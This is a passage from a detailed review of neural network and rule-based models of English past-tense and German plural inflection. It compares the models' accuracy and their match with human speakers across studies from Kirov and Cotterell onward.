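An encoder-decoder network is two networks that run one after the other. The encoder reads the stem sound by sound, replacing each sound with a list of 300 numbers that training adjusts. It is recurrent, meaning that it carries a running summary from each sound to the next, so its record of the "k" in "walk" also reflects the sounds before it. Kirov and Cotterell's encoder also reads the word backwards.

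The decoder writes the past tense, again one sound at a time. Before each choice it looks back at the encoder's records through a mechanism called attention, a set of weights that decide how much each sound of the stem counts at that moment. It then gives a score to every possible next sound, and to a symbol that means "stop", and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(sound) = e^(its score) / (the sum of e^(score) over all the options)

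Suppose the decoder has written the sounds of "walk" and scores "t" at 6, "d" at 2, "stop" at 1 and everything else far lower. The probability of "t" is then about 98%, so the result is probably "walked". Training adjusts the network's numbers to make the correct past tense of each verb on the list more probable.

### Accuracy on real verbs

Kirov and Cotterell took 4,039 verbs from CELEX, a database of English words, 168 of them labelled irregular. They trained the network on 80% of the verbs and kept 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test. After 100 passes through the training verbs, the network gave the right past tense for 99.8% of them overall and for 97.6% of the irregular ones. On the test verbs, which it had not seen before, it got 98.9% of the regulars and 28.6% of the irregulars right.

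The last figure is based on only about 17 verbs (a tenth of 168), so one verb changes the score by about six points. The same network got 53.3% of the irregular verbs in the tuning set right. Kirov and Cotterell list five unseen irregulars that it got right in the test. Three of them, "retold", "partook" and "withdrew", are prefixed versions of verbs it had trained on. The other two are "slung", which follows "flung" and "clung", and "forsook", which seems to follow "took".

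All the other unseen irregulars were overregularised, like "throwed", and there were no blends like "ated". The few errors on unseen regular verbs changed a vowel, as in "drooled" for "drawled". One of them, "thun" for "thinned", looks like an over-irregularisation by analogy with "spin" and "spun", but it is a single case among roughly 770 unseen regulars.

Kirov and Cotterell also trained one network to produce four forms of each verb, with a marker in the input specifying which form to produce. It learned the past tense in fewer passes through the training data than a network trained only on the past tense, though its final accuracy was not significantly different. This supports Plunkett and Juola's earlier answer to the objection that networks can't share a sound pattern across endings.

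Different researchers have reported different scores for the rule learner on irregular verbs. When Kirov and Cotterell ran the Minimal Generalization Learner with its default settings, it got every unseen regular verb right but every irregular verb wrong, including those in its training list. The program's confidence formula predicts this, because with z at 1 an irregular pattern would need more than twenty verbs and no exceptions to beat the general -ed rule.

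Yet Wiemerslage and colleagues reported in 2022 that the same program got 38% of unseen irregulars right, while the best of their five network designs averaged 20%. A network of Kirov and Cotterell's design averaged 9%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 21 irregular verbs, of which the program got eight right and that network about two. Wiemerslage and colleagues used Albright and Hayes's longer list and divided it differently, but neither change seems enough to explain the difference between 0% and 38%, which they don't discuss. Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models*, attribute much of the confusion about these networks to inconsistent training and evaluation, and this difference looks like an example.

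In 2022, Ma and Gao checked Kirov and Cotterell's verb list against a dictionary and found 14 verbs whose regular or irregular label did not match the listed past tense. For instance, "dream" was labelled irregular but listed with the past tense "dreamed", so a network that answered "dreamed" could be counted as getting an irregular verb right. The list also had "costed" as the past tense of "cost".

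### What happens when the mix of verbs changes

Ma and Gao corrected the list and used it to test how the proportion of irregular verbs affects what a network learns. Their networks were small transformers, in which each sound can draw directly on every other sound in the word, with no running summary in between. They held back 60 regular and 20 irregular verbs for testing. Some training lists contained each verb once, and others repeated verbs according to how often people use them. In three further versions the network saw all the irregular training verbs in every pass but only a small sample of the regular ones. These are the results for the plainest version of the network, averaged over five copies:

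| Training list | Irregular share of the items | Unseen regulars right | Unseen irregulars right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each verb once, verbs like "knit" treated as regular | 3.4% | 99.0% | 4% |
| Each verb once, verbs like "knit" treated as irregular | 4.1% | 97.0% | 2% |
| All verbs repeated by frequency of use | 31.3% | 98.0% | 11% |
| Only irregular verbs repeated by frequency | 92.3% | 95.7% | 22% |
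| 283 regular and 129 irregular verbs per pass | 31.3% | 77.0% | 21% |
| 129 of each per pass | 50.0% | 72.7% | 23% |
| 48 regular and 129 irregular verbs per pass | 72.6% | 58.7% | 32% |

In *Are Neural Networks Good Linguistic Models?*, a talk for teenagers, Payne (2025) repeats Gary Marcus's 1995 prediction that networks will always match the distribution of their input, and adds that nobody has yet disproved it. The fourth row is a counterexample if the distribution counts every occurrence of a verb, because more than nine in ten training items were irregular and the network still inflected 95.7% of new regular verbs correctly. If the distribution counts each verb only once, the result is consistent with the prediction, because about 96% of the different verbs in the training list were regular.

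Accuracy on regular verbs falls sharply in the last three rows. Ma and Gao attribute this to type frequency, but it may also be due to less training, since those networks saw about 18,000 to 41,000 training items in all, against more than 100,000 for the networks in the first two rows. The comparison between the first two rows is cleaner, but they differ in the treatment of only 32 verbs. Across all the versions that Ma and Gao tried, this difference changed accuracy on regular verbs by an average of 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 2.0.

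Ma and Gao conclude that the networks learned something like an abstract category of regular verbs. The networks' sensitivity to the number of different verbs doesn't show this, since the Generalized Context Model, which has no rules, is just as sensitive when it counts each verb once. More direct evidence comes from networks that learned to write "regular" or "irregular" before the past tense. When Ma and Gao replaced that label with the correct one, accuracy on unseen irregulars rose from 10% to 54% in one version. The network could often find the right vowel change, but had put the verb in the wrong class. However, the training data marked every verb as regular or irregular, so the experiment can't show that a network would form these classes unaided.

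Their error counts are useful because they cover many networks. In the tests behind the first four rows and their variants, 2,755 of the 3,068 errors on irregular verbs were regularisations such as "seeked". Of the 251 errors on regular verbs, 144 were over-irregularisations, such as a past tense of "fine" that rhymes with "town". Judging by the size of the tests, the networks over-irregularised about 1.5% of the regular verbs they had to inflect. Xu and Pinker found a rate of 0.2% in children, who were mostly using verbs they had heard before.

 

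### The match with people on invented verbs

Kirov and Cotterell tested one trained copy of their network on Albright and Hayes's verbs. Its Spearman correlation with people's production probabilities was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. The Minimal Generalization Learner's correlations were 0.35 and 0.36, so the network seemed to be the better model of people.

In 2019 Corkery and colleagues trained 20 copies of Kirov and Cotterell's network with different random seeds. All of them learned the real verbs about as well as the original had, but their correlations with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell had reported 0.48 for regular forms, which is near the top of the copies' range, and 0.45 for irregular forms, which is higher than any copy's result. The likeliest past tense of an invented verb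 was nearly always the same across copies, but the second likeliest rarely was.

Treating 50 copies as 50 speakers gave 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. Like people, these simulated speakers tended to give more irregular answers to verbs that resemble many real irregulars. They also gave fewer odd answers than people did. Their main fault was producing too many irregular forms. They favoured an irregular past tense for four of the verbs. People did so only for "chind", which they left unchanged, while the networks chose "chound".

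Corkery and colleagues examined the network's encoder to find the reason. Its representations group verbs by their final sounds, so "strip", "grip" and "trip" lie close together, as do "clip" and "flip". When the researchers reversed the order of the sounds in every word, the groups still followed the original endings, so the network had learned to identify the part of the word that matters for the English past tense, wherever it came in the input. But this grouping doesn't explain all the network's answers. The invented verb "stip" lies among regular verbs, and the network still gave it the past tense "stup".

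The networks did worse than the older rule learner on six of eight measures, one for each combination of two kinds of correlation, two kinds of human data and two kinds of past tense. Both exceptions came from the 50 copies taken together.

In 2022, Wiemerslage and colleagues tested whether another design would do better. They trained ten copies each of a transformer and four recurrent networks. The recurrent networks read in one direction or both, with or without attention. The transformer matched people best, with a correlation of 0.58 with their ratings for both regular and irregular forms. Its copies also differed less from one another than those of most of the recurrent networks. But it had about 7.4 million parameters, compared with 0.93 million for the largest recurrent network, so its advantage may come from its size rather than its design.

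The table collects Spearman's correlations from the three studies that used the same measure.

| Study and model | People's productions, regular | People's productions, irregular | People's ratings, regular | People's ratings, irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirov and Cotterell, 2018: one recurrent network | 0.48 | 0.45 | | |
| Same study: rule learner | 0.35 | 0.36 | | |
| Corkery and colleagues, 2019: average of 10 separate networks | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
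| Same study: 50 networks as 50 speakers | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Same study: rule learner | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2022: same recurrent design | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Same study: transformer | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Same study: rule learner | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

In both later studies, the recurrent network scored well below the 2018 result for regular forms. The transformer's lead is less certain, because with 58 verbs a correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.67. Comparisons between the models are somewhat more reliable than that range suggests, since all were tested on the same verbs, but a lead of 0.58 over 0.50 could still be due to chance. The rule learner's scores also changed between 2019 and 2022, falling from 0.57 to 0.49 for ratings of irregular forms, probably because Wiemerslage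 and colleagues had removed a fifth of the verbs from its training list.

Adding attention to the bidirectional recurrent network made it more accurate but no closer to people. Its accuracy on unseen regular verbs rose from 83% to 97%, while its correlation with people's irregular productions fell from 0.44 to 0.36.

### Closer to people on new verbs, worse on old ones

Corkery and colleagues suspected that 100 passes through the verbs was too much training, so they checked the networks after every ten. The networks matched people best after the first ten passes, at 0.47 for regular forms and 0.50 for irregular ones, but at that stage they got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs in their training list right. Adult English speakers don't routinely say "goed" and "speaked", so Corkery and colleagues did not count the networks at that stage as good models of people.

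Ma and Gao found something similar. Across all their settings, the Pearson correlation with people's regular productions ranged from −0.19 to 0.70. The plain network that had seen each verb once got 99% of unseen regulars right but had a correlation of only 0.01. The correlation was 0.62 for the network that saw equal numbers of regular and irregular verbs in each pass, although it got only 73% of unseen regulars right.

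A likely reason is that the networks become more overconfident about invented verbs as they train. In Corkery and colleagues' networks, the average probability of the top answer rose from 0.92 after ten passes to 0.97 after 100. People can be sure that the past tense of "bleed" is "bled" and still be unsure about the invented verb "gleed". In Ma and Gao's verb-by-verb comparison, people produced at least one irregular form for every invented verb except "nace", while the two settings that Ma and Gao singled out as the best match produced only regular forms for 27 and 36 of the 58 verbs.

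The same objection applies to the rule learner. In Kirov and Cotterell's run it got every real irregular verb wrong, including those it had trained on, which is worse than the 6.5% that counted against the networks. Its defenders can reply that it models how people treat new words, and that speakers also have a memory for "went" that blocks the rule. But that memory is a second component added to the program, and a network that had stopped training after ten passes could use it too.

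### Whether the faults belong to networks as such

Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Some Innate Characteristics of Neural Models of Morphological Inflection*, conclude that modern networks have not solved the problems that critics found in the 1980s and 1990s. Their journal article, *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection* (2025), lists over-irregularisation among the remaining faults. They suggest that such faults are inherent in this class of models. Corkery and colleagues' four verbs and Ma and Gao's 144 errors fit the claim that the faults remain. The claim that they are inherent is harder to establish from English, because the same transformer design can match people well or not at all depending on its training list.

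Payne and Kodner also object to the number of verbs in the training list. In a conference poster, they contrast the 500 to 1,000 words that a child learns from with the 3,500 verbs, each in all its forms, that they say Kirov and Cotterell's network learned from. The main network in fact trained on only the past tenses of about 3,200 verbs, but that is still several times more verbs than a young child knows. This is a serious objection to treating the network as a model of a child, which Kirov and Cotterell say they do not do. The long list is more realistic for a comparison with Albright and Hayes's participants, who were adults and knew thousands of verbs.

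## The German plural, where the supposed default is rare

The English past tense can't show whether a network has learned a default ending, because -ed is both the default and by far the most common pattern. A network that produces "ploamphed" may have learned to add -ed when nothing about a verb favours another form, or it may give an unfamiliar verb the ending most verbs take. These explanations predict different answers only in a language whose default ending is rare. In *German inflection* (1995), Marcus, Brinkmann and colleagues argued that German is such a language, and that its plurals show speakers must have rules.

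### Five patterns and no majority

German nouns form the plural with one of four endings or with no ending at all. Beser (2021), in *Falling Through the Gaps*, gives these counts from CELEX, the database that Kirov and Cotterell used for English:

| Ending | Example | Nouns | Share of nouns | Share of nouns in running text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | Frau, Frauen (women) | 12,365 | 48% | 45% |
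| -e | Hund, Hunde (dogs) | 6,836 | 27% | 21% |
| none | Daumen, Daumen (thumbs) | 4,320 | 17% | 29% |
| -er | Kind, Kinder (children) | 1,067 | 4% | 3% |
| -s | Auto, Autos (cars) | 1,061 | 4% | 2% |

Some plurals also change the stem vowel, as in "Wald" and "Wälder" (forests). This change is called umlaut, and most of the studies below ignore it and count only the ending. The share of -s varies with the word list, from the 2.6% cited in *Modeling morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen, 2021) to the roughly 7% that Pinker gives, but -s is not common in any list.

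A noun's gender and sound both help predict its plural. Every German noun is masculine, feminine or neuter, as its article shows ("der", "die" or "das"). About 97% of feminine nouns take -(e)n, while masculine and neuter nouns mostly take -e or no ending. Nouns that end in a full vowel, like "Auto", generally take -s. But even nouns that rhyme can take different endings, as "Kind" (child) and "Rind" (cow) take -er while "Wind" takes -e.

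### The argument that -s is the default

Few nouns take -s, and those that do are an odd assortment. Marcus, Brinkmann and colleagues list many of them in a shorter 1993 paper, also called *German Inflection*. The members of a family called Mann are "die Manns", although the plural of "Mann" (man) is "Männer". Cadets are "Kadetten", but Kadett cars are "Kadetts". Speakers also put -s on imitations of sounds ("Kuckucks"), shortened words ("Wessis", for West Germans), acronyms ("GmbHs", a type of company), and conjunctions used as nouns ("wenns" and "abers", ifs and buts). Foreign words that German has not fully absorbed, such as "Café", often take it too. The linguist Klaus-Michael Köpcke found that about half of 182 recent borrowings did.

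These words have no sound or meaning in common, so analogy doesn't easily explain why speakers choose -s, and neither does frequency, because -s is rare. Marcus and colleagues argue that speakers can't rely on their memory of ordinary nouns for any of these words, so they fall back on a rule that adds -s to any noun, whatever it sounds like. A network that learns only from sound and frequency should give unfamiliar nouns one of the common endings rather than -s.

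They tested this with 24 invented one-syllable nouns. Half were rhymes, such as "Pund", which rhymes with "Hund" (dog), "Pfund" (pound) and "Grund" (reason). The other half were non-rhymes, such as "Bnöhk" and "Plaupf", which combine sounds in ways that German allows but doesn't use. Each noun was presented as an ordinary noun, a surname or a foreign word. As an ordinary noun, "Klot" was the name of a little thingamajig, and participants rated sentences about three "Klot", "Klote", "Klots" and so on in a toolbox.

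The 1993 paper reports average ratings from 40 adults in northern Germany, on a scale where 5 is best. For each person and noun, it compares the -s form with whichever other form that person rated highest. This choice favours the rival theory, since the best of several ratings tends to be high.

| Noun presented as | Best other form, rhymes | Best other form, non-rhymes | -s form, rhymes | -s form, non-rhymes |
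|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noun | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Foreign word | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Surname | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

When ordinary nouns and foreign words were unusual, people rated the -s plural higher and the other plurals lower. For surnames, they strongly preferred -s, and rhyme made no difference. Marcus and colleagues had predicted these results from a default rule. But the ratings of ordinary nouns show only a tendency, because the -s form did not score higher on average than the best other form, even for non-rhymes. It scored higher in 31% of individual ratings and tied in another 24%.

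In the 1995 paper, which reports ratings from 48 people, the -s form was rated highest for 2 of the 12 rhymes and 7 of the 12 non-rhymes. Overall, -e got the highest ratings, but -s was the only ending that people rated higher on non-rhymes than on rhymes. Harald Clahsen, one of the paper's authors, later treated that difference as crucial evidence that -s is the only German default.

### Other endings that behave like defaults

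In 1988 Köpcke tested invented nouns and found that speakers nearly always gave -(e)n to feminine nouns ending in a weak "e". They tended to give one-syllable nouns -e if they were masculine or neuter and -(e)n if they were feminine. Köpcke explained these choices partly by how clearly an ending signals a plural. The ending -(e)n is a clear signal because few singular nouns end in it, whereas many end in -er. Marcus and colleagues replied that Köpcke presented the nouns in isolation, so speakers would have treated them as ordinary German nouns, and any theory predicts that analogy guides the plurals of those.

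Their reply uses surnames, acronyms and other special cases as the main evidence for -s, but other endings appear there too. Indefrey (1999) argues in *Some problems with the lexical status of nondefault inflection* that speakers extend -(e)n and -e further than analogy would allow. When an acronym or the name of a letter can't easily take -s because of how it sounds, speakers use another ending, as in "X-e" for several letters X and "MAZen" for several video recordings (from the acronym "MAZ"). If -s were the only ending that could go on any noun, speakers would have no other ending to use in these cases. Marcus and colleagues could answer that these plurals are analogies to similar-sounding nouns, though it isn't obvious which nouns those would be.

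Many grammarians describe German as having a default plural ending for each gender. *Left of Number* (Eisenberg and Sayatz, 2004) calls this the more traditional position. On this view, each gender has exactly one unmarked (ordinary) plural ending in the core vocabulary, where -s is marked (special). The linguist Joan Bybee took an intermediate view, in which -s is the default but is less productive than other endings because so few nouns have it.

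Surnames may also be weaker evidence for a general rule than the ratings suggest. German family names always take -s, so a speaker could learn this as a fact about family names alone. In 2000 Ulrike Hahn and Ramin Nakisa re-examined the 1995 ratings and found that people had rated -s much higher for family names than for other names, such as first names. If speakers simply used -s for any name, the kind of name should matter less.

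### Counting exceptions

Under the Tolerance Principle, a rule for N words can be productive only if it has at most N / ln N exceptions. For 25,649 German nouns, the limit is about 2,526. The ending -s has 24,588 exceptions and -(e)n has 13,284, so neither is productive for German nouns as a whole, and by this principle no other ending is either.

A rule for a smaller group of nouns can have few enough exceptions to pass. If 97% of feminine nouns take -(e)n, the exceptions stay under the limit however many feminine nouns a speaker knows. In 2021, Caleb Belth and colleagues built a program on this idea that divides nouns by gender and by their last letters until it reaches groups small and uniform enough for a rule to pass.

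One-syllable nouns, the kind Marcus and colleagues invented, are harder. A word list that McCurdy and colleagues used for their German network has 570 of them, and 66.5% take -e. That leaves about 191 exceptions, more than the limit of about 90. A speaker who considered only the number of syllables would therefore have no productive ending, and different speakers might well give different plurals. This fits the variety in people's answers better than a single default does. As with "gleed", though, the result depends on which group of words we assume the speaker uses.

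The same word list weakens one of Marcus and colleagues' assumptions. They thought that testing one-syllable nouns worked against their hypothesis, because such words rarely take -s. In this list 12.5% of one-syllable nouns take -s, three times its share of all nouns. A speaker who gave "Plaupf" an -s might therefore be following the pattern of other short words, many of which may be borrowings.

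### Whether a default rule improves a model

*Where Defaults Don't Help* (Nakisa and Hahn, 1996) tested whether adding a default rule makes a model better at predicting German plurals. Nakisa and Hahn took 8,598 nouns from CELEX, used about half for training, and gave three models the sounds of each singular but not its gender. The simplest model copied the plural type of the most similar training noun. The others were the Generalized Context Model and a network with hidden units. Each had to choose among 15 plural types, counting umlauts and other stem changes.

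Nakisa and Hahn also built a hybrid version of each model, based on Marcus and colleagues' theory. They removed the 282 nouns that take -s from its training list and had it add -s whenever its memory failed. Memory failed in the simplest model when no known noun was close enough to the new one, and in the others when no plural type scored high enough. They tried every possible cutoff for closeness or score and kept the one that worked best.

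| Model | Correct on new nouns | Best result with an -s rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar noun | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Generalized Context Model | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| Network | 83.5% | about 82% |

The rule never helped, because the nouns that take -s are not far enough from the others in sound. A cutoff that gives -s to more of them also gives it to nouns that should take another ending. To see when a rule would help, Nakisa and Hahn invented two miniature languages in which each noun is a point on a map. In one, all five plural types formed clusters of the same size, and the model without the rule did better. In the other, the nouns with the default ending were scattered across the map while the rest formed tight clusters, and the model with the rule did better. Its advantage came from default nouns on the edges of a cluster, which a model that relies on similarity assigns to the cluster.

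The second language meets the conditions under which Hare, Elman and Daugherty's networks learned a default, and Nakisa and Hahn's results suggest that German does not meet them. However, Nakisa and Hahn tested the models on dictionary nouns, which include hardly any of the special cases on Marcus and colleagues' list. They found that a default rule doesn't improve predictions for ordinary nouns, but the differences were small, and the results don't show how speakers form the plural of a surname or an acronym.

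### Asking for a plural instead of a rating

In *No default plural marker in Modern High German* (2016), Zaretsky, Müller and Lange gave the same 24 nouns to 585 adults, most of them recruited at universities in Hesse. They presented each noun as an ordinary German word and asked participants to write down the first plural that came to mind. They preferred this to ratings because people can accept a form they never use. In earlier research, adults had produced 12 different plurals for the invented feminine noun "Kland". "Klände", like "Hände" (hands), was the most common and "Klands" was fairly rare.

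They also objected that the study in the 1995 paper had too few participants. They calculated that it needed at least 128 to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and that with 48 it had only a 40% chance. This objection is probably too strong. The usual figure for a study that puts different people in each condition is 128, but in the 1993 version every participant rated both rhymes and non-rhymes, a design that needs far fewer people.

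The answers themselves are a more serious challenge. Zaretsky and Lange found that people chose -s much less often than the ratings had suggested. Speakers also used both -(e)n and -s more for non-rhymes than for rhymes, and Zaretsky and Lange concluded that -(e)n, -e and -s are all productive. They published results from 585 speakers in a separate paper.

Two differences between the studies may have raised the ratings of -s. The 1993 raters came from northern Germany, where, according to Köpcke, people use -s in some words that take -(e)n farther south, such as "Mädels" for "Mädeln" (girls). McCurdy and colleagues suggest that seeing some invented words as surnames may have made -s seem more acceptable for the others.

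### Speakers and a network on the same nouns

McCurdy and colleagues gave speakers and a network each noun alone and always as neuter. Their network, of the same type as Kirov and Cotterell's, read a symbol for gender and then the letters of the singular. It trained on 8,694 nouns and got 88.8% of the plurals in a separate test set right. The table shows the percentage of plurals with each ending for the 24 invented nouns, from 150 speakers and from 25 trained copies of the network:

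| Ending | Speakers, rhymes | Speakers, non-rhymes | Network, rhymes | Network, non-rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45 | 45 | 68 | 92 |
| -(e)n | 25 | 35 | 6 | 3 |
| -er | 17 | 7 | 22 | 3 |
| -s | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| none | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| other | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both speakers and the network gave -er much more often to rhymes, as analogy predicts, since "Pind" sounds like "Kind", whose plural is "Kinder". On non-rhymes, speakers used -(e)n more and -s slightly more, while the network gave nearly everything -e. The speakers' -s answers rose from 75 on rhymes to 116 out of 1,800 on non-rhymes, which is still fewer than one in fifteen. So -s does become more common on unusual nouns, as Marcus and colleagues said, but -(e)n increases more.

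The network favoured -e, which is not the most common German plural ending overall. In its word list, -(e)n is the most common at 37%, but only 3% of neuter nouns take it. The most frequent ending is -e among neuter nouns (52%), one-syllable nouns (67%) and nouns that rhyme with the invented ones (73%). McCurdy and colleagues therefore accept that the network found the best ending for the context. It also learned a minority pattern, since most German nouns don't take -e. But it did not reproduce the variation among speakers, or their greater use of other endings when a noun sounds strange.

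The network's less likely answers also differed from those of speakers. For "Spert", one copy's five most likely plurals were "Sperte", "Spelte", "Spente", "Sperten" and "Fspern", three of which change the stem's consonants. Within each ending, the network's choice of nouns did not correlate significantly with the speakers'. Of the five main patterns in real nouns, it did worst on -s, but it did much better on -er, which is equally rare. Nouns that take -er tend to resemble one another, which is often not true of nouns that take -s.

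The same speakers' ratings complicate the comparison because they favoured -(e)n. On a scale from 1 to 5, -(e)n averaged 3.73 for rhymes and 3.84 for non-rhymes, against 3.53 and 3.51 for -e. The -s forms averaged 2.39 and 2.52, far below their ratings in the 1993 study. A model would therefore rank -e first if it reproduced people's answers, but -(e)n first if it reproduced their ratings. McCurdy and colleagues don't know how one network should represent both. In both the answers and the ratings, however, -(e)n and -s did better with unusual nouns than with ordinary-sounding ones, and -s did not come first.

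### How much gender counts

The choice to make every noun neuter affected the results. McCurdy, Lopez and Goldwater (2020) tested 92 speakers and 25 copies of the network on the same nouns in all three genders in a companion study, *Conditioning, but on which distribution?*. A learner that relies on statistics should pay close attention to gender. For example, the plural of the feminine "Wahl" (vote) is "Wahlen", while the plural of the neuter "Mal" (time), which rhymes with it, is "Male".

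The speakers paid little attention to it. They gave -(e)n to 33% of feminine nouns and 26% of the others. In Zaretsky and Lange's data the corresponding figures were 33% and 19%, and -e was the most frequent answer for feminine nouns as well. The network's answers changed much more with gender. McCurdy and colleagues then calculated how well the answers for each combination of noun and gender correlated with the shares of the endings in real German, first among all nouns and then among nouns of the same gender:

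| | Shares among all nouns | Shares among nouns of the same gender |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Network | 0.41 | 0.62 |

This helps to explain the earlier result. In the larger survey, speakers gave -(e)n to 30% of nouns they had been told were neuter. That is about ten times the ending's share among real neuter nouns, but not far from its share among all nouns. The network resembled speakers less because it used the gender symbol better than they used the article.

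It is less clear why speakers ignored such a good clue. McCurdy and colleagues suggest that they rely more on a word's form. One-syllable nouns ending in a consonant are mostly masculine, so speakers may have little practice using feminine gender with them. When the researchers compared the answers only with real nouns of this shape, the speakers' correlations rose to 0.78 for the overall shares and 0.70 for the shares by gender, a difference that could be due to chance. Alternatively, people filling in a survey may look at the strange noun and skim over the article, in which case the result is weaker evidence of how they inflect new words in conversation.

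### What a recurrent network uses to choose an ending

Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes*, looked inside a simpler recurrent network to find out how it chooses plurals. The network read each noun once from left to right and had no attention, so all its information about the word had to pass through one set of numbers before it wrote the plural. They thought this was closer to how people process words. They trained five copies on about 46,000 nouns from Wiktionary, an online dictionary. The copies predicted the last letter of the plural correctly for 92.3% of unseen nouns, compared with 89.0% for Belth and colleagues' rule program.

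Dankers and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from the network's internal state after each letter, which plural ending it would choose. The classifiers could recognise -(e)n as soon as the network had read the gender symbol, which came before the noun. For the other endings, the predictions improved as the network read on, and the last few letters helped most. Belth and colleagues' program uses the same clues, gender and final letters, for its rules. When Dankers and colleagues replaced the gender symbol of real nouns with the feminine one, most of the network's plurals changed to -(e)n.

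A classifier can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the network's internal state. They took nouns to which the network had given the wrong ending, shifted the state in the direction that the classifier associated with the right ending, and let the network continue. This corrected 43% of the errors on nouns that should take -(e)n, 18% to 25% on nouns that should take -e, -er or no ending, and only about 9% on nouns that should take -s. The network uses the information the classifiers found, but it seems to have no consistent internal signal for -s.

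On the invented nouns, this network seemed at first to pass Marcus and colleagues' test. It used -s fairly often, and more often for non-rhymes than for rhymes. But when Dankers and colleagues trained 95 more copies of it, the difference was not statistically reliable. An older recurrent network built by Rainer Goebel and Peter Indefrey had also shown this difference, though it rarely used -s.

The researchers also found that one reason the network gave -s so often was that the invented nouns were short. The nouns in the Wiktionary list have 11 letters on average, and those that take -s have 8, while the invented nouns have fewer than 5. To test whether length mattered, the researchers lengthened real nouns by putting "See", "Haupt" or "Lieblings" (favourite) in front. The last part of a German compound decides its plural, so the correct ending stayed the same, but the network gave -s less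 often as the words got longer. It had learned a shortcut based on length that works for many nouns but fails on compounds. Short words do take -s more often in German, so speakers may also make some use of length, but a speaker who knows "Autos" would still use -s in "Lieblingsautos" (favourite cars).

A network that adds -s to "Plaupf" may therefore be responding to the word's length rather than its strangeness. A test would need long non-rhymes and short rhymes to separate the two, but all 24 nouns in the standard set are short.

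### Transformers and a model built on meaning

Wiemerslage and colleagues trained their transformer and four recurrent networks on McCurdy and colleagues' German nouns and compared them with the same speakers. The transformer's scores for the plurals correlated best with people's ratings:

| Ending | Transformer | Network of Kirov and Cotterell's type |
|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| -e | 0.59 | 0.44 |
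| none | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| -er | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| -s | 0.71 | 0.39 |

The correlation of 0.71 for -s is the highest for any ending, although with 24 nouns the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The transformer also gave -s plurals a much higher average probability for non-rhymes than for rhymes, as Marcus and colleagues' account requires of people. But its first choices resembled people's responses less than its scores did. It produced -(e)n second most often, as speakers do and none of the recurrent networks did, though it overused -e, especially for non-rhymes. Wiemerslage and colleagues warn that the good match on -s may come from the length shortcut.

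The result also depends on the training list. Beser trained 25 copies each of a transformer and a recurrent network on 4,000 German nouns, fewer than half as many as Wiemerslage and colleagues used, and compared them with the same speakers' answers. Neither matched the speakers well on any ending. For -s, Beser's transformer had a correlation of 0.01 with what speakers produced, whereas Wiemerslage and colleagues' transformer had 0.50.

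Heitmeier and colleagues tried a different kind of model, linear discriminative learning. It learns one table of weights that turns a word's letters into numbers representing its meaning, and another that turns those numbers back into letters. It has no stems, endings or hidden units. To form the plural of an invented noun, the model estimates a meaning from the noun's letters, replaces the part that stands for "singular" with one for "plural", and turns the result back into letters.

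They used only the 12 rhymes, because the non-rhymes contain many letter combinations that were not in the model's training data. In the first run, the model's best answer was a plausible plural for 7 of the 12, and 5 of those ended in -en. They then changed how the model coded letters and gave the stem's meaning more weight than the plural's. The five best candidates now included an -en plural for 10 of the 12 nouns and -e and -er plurals for 8 each, which is closer to the variety of speakers' answers. The candidates also included odd forms such as "Pundene", but no plurals in -s.

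Heitmeier and colleagues think the lack of -s in the model's answers fits with how rarely speakers use it. But they changed the settings after seeing that the model's first answers didn't match people's, so its more varied later answers are weak evidence about how people inflect new nouns. Their simulation also left out the non-rhymes, the nouns at issue in the dispute over -s.

### Whether the networks failed or the description was wrong

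German speakers choose -s for about 6% of non-rhymes and use -(e)n more often, so they would mostly fail a test that expected -s on unusual nouns. Marcus and colleagues were right that -s becomes more common on unusual words, but later studies don't support the claim that this is true only of -s. A network therefore can't be faulted for lacking a default that speakers rarely use on such nouns.

Marcus and colleagues' prediction about networks has held up better. They said that a network would extend frequent patterns to unfamiliar nouns, and McCurdy and colleagues' recurrent network did, giving -e to 92% of the non-rhymes. The network was close to speakers in how often it used -s, which it gave to 3% of all the invented nouns against the speakers' 5%. The large gap was in -(e)n, at 5% against 30%. Most of that gap could come from the network putting too much weight on gender, which a learner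 can do with or without rules. The transformer matched people's ratings better, which is another reason not to treat the recurrent network's failure as a limit on networks in general.

Special cases such as surnames, acronyms and foreign words are still the best evidence for a default rule, and none of these experiments gave them to a network. If a model receives only letters and a gender symbol, its input doesn't show that "Bral" is a surname. Marcus and colleagues conceded that a network with a signal for ordinary nouns might learn from a few examples that other words take -s. They doubted that it would also learn to give -s to every name, however ordinary it sounds, and to unusual nouns that are not names. This could be tested by training a network on nouns with such a signal, then comparing its plurals for invented surnames, acronyms and foreign words with those that speakers produce.

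## Whether models make children's errors while they learn

Researchers compared most of the networks described so far with people only after the networks had finished training. That is reasonable when the people are adults, but children say "goed" while they are still learning, so comparing a model with children requires its answers at many stages of training.

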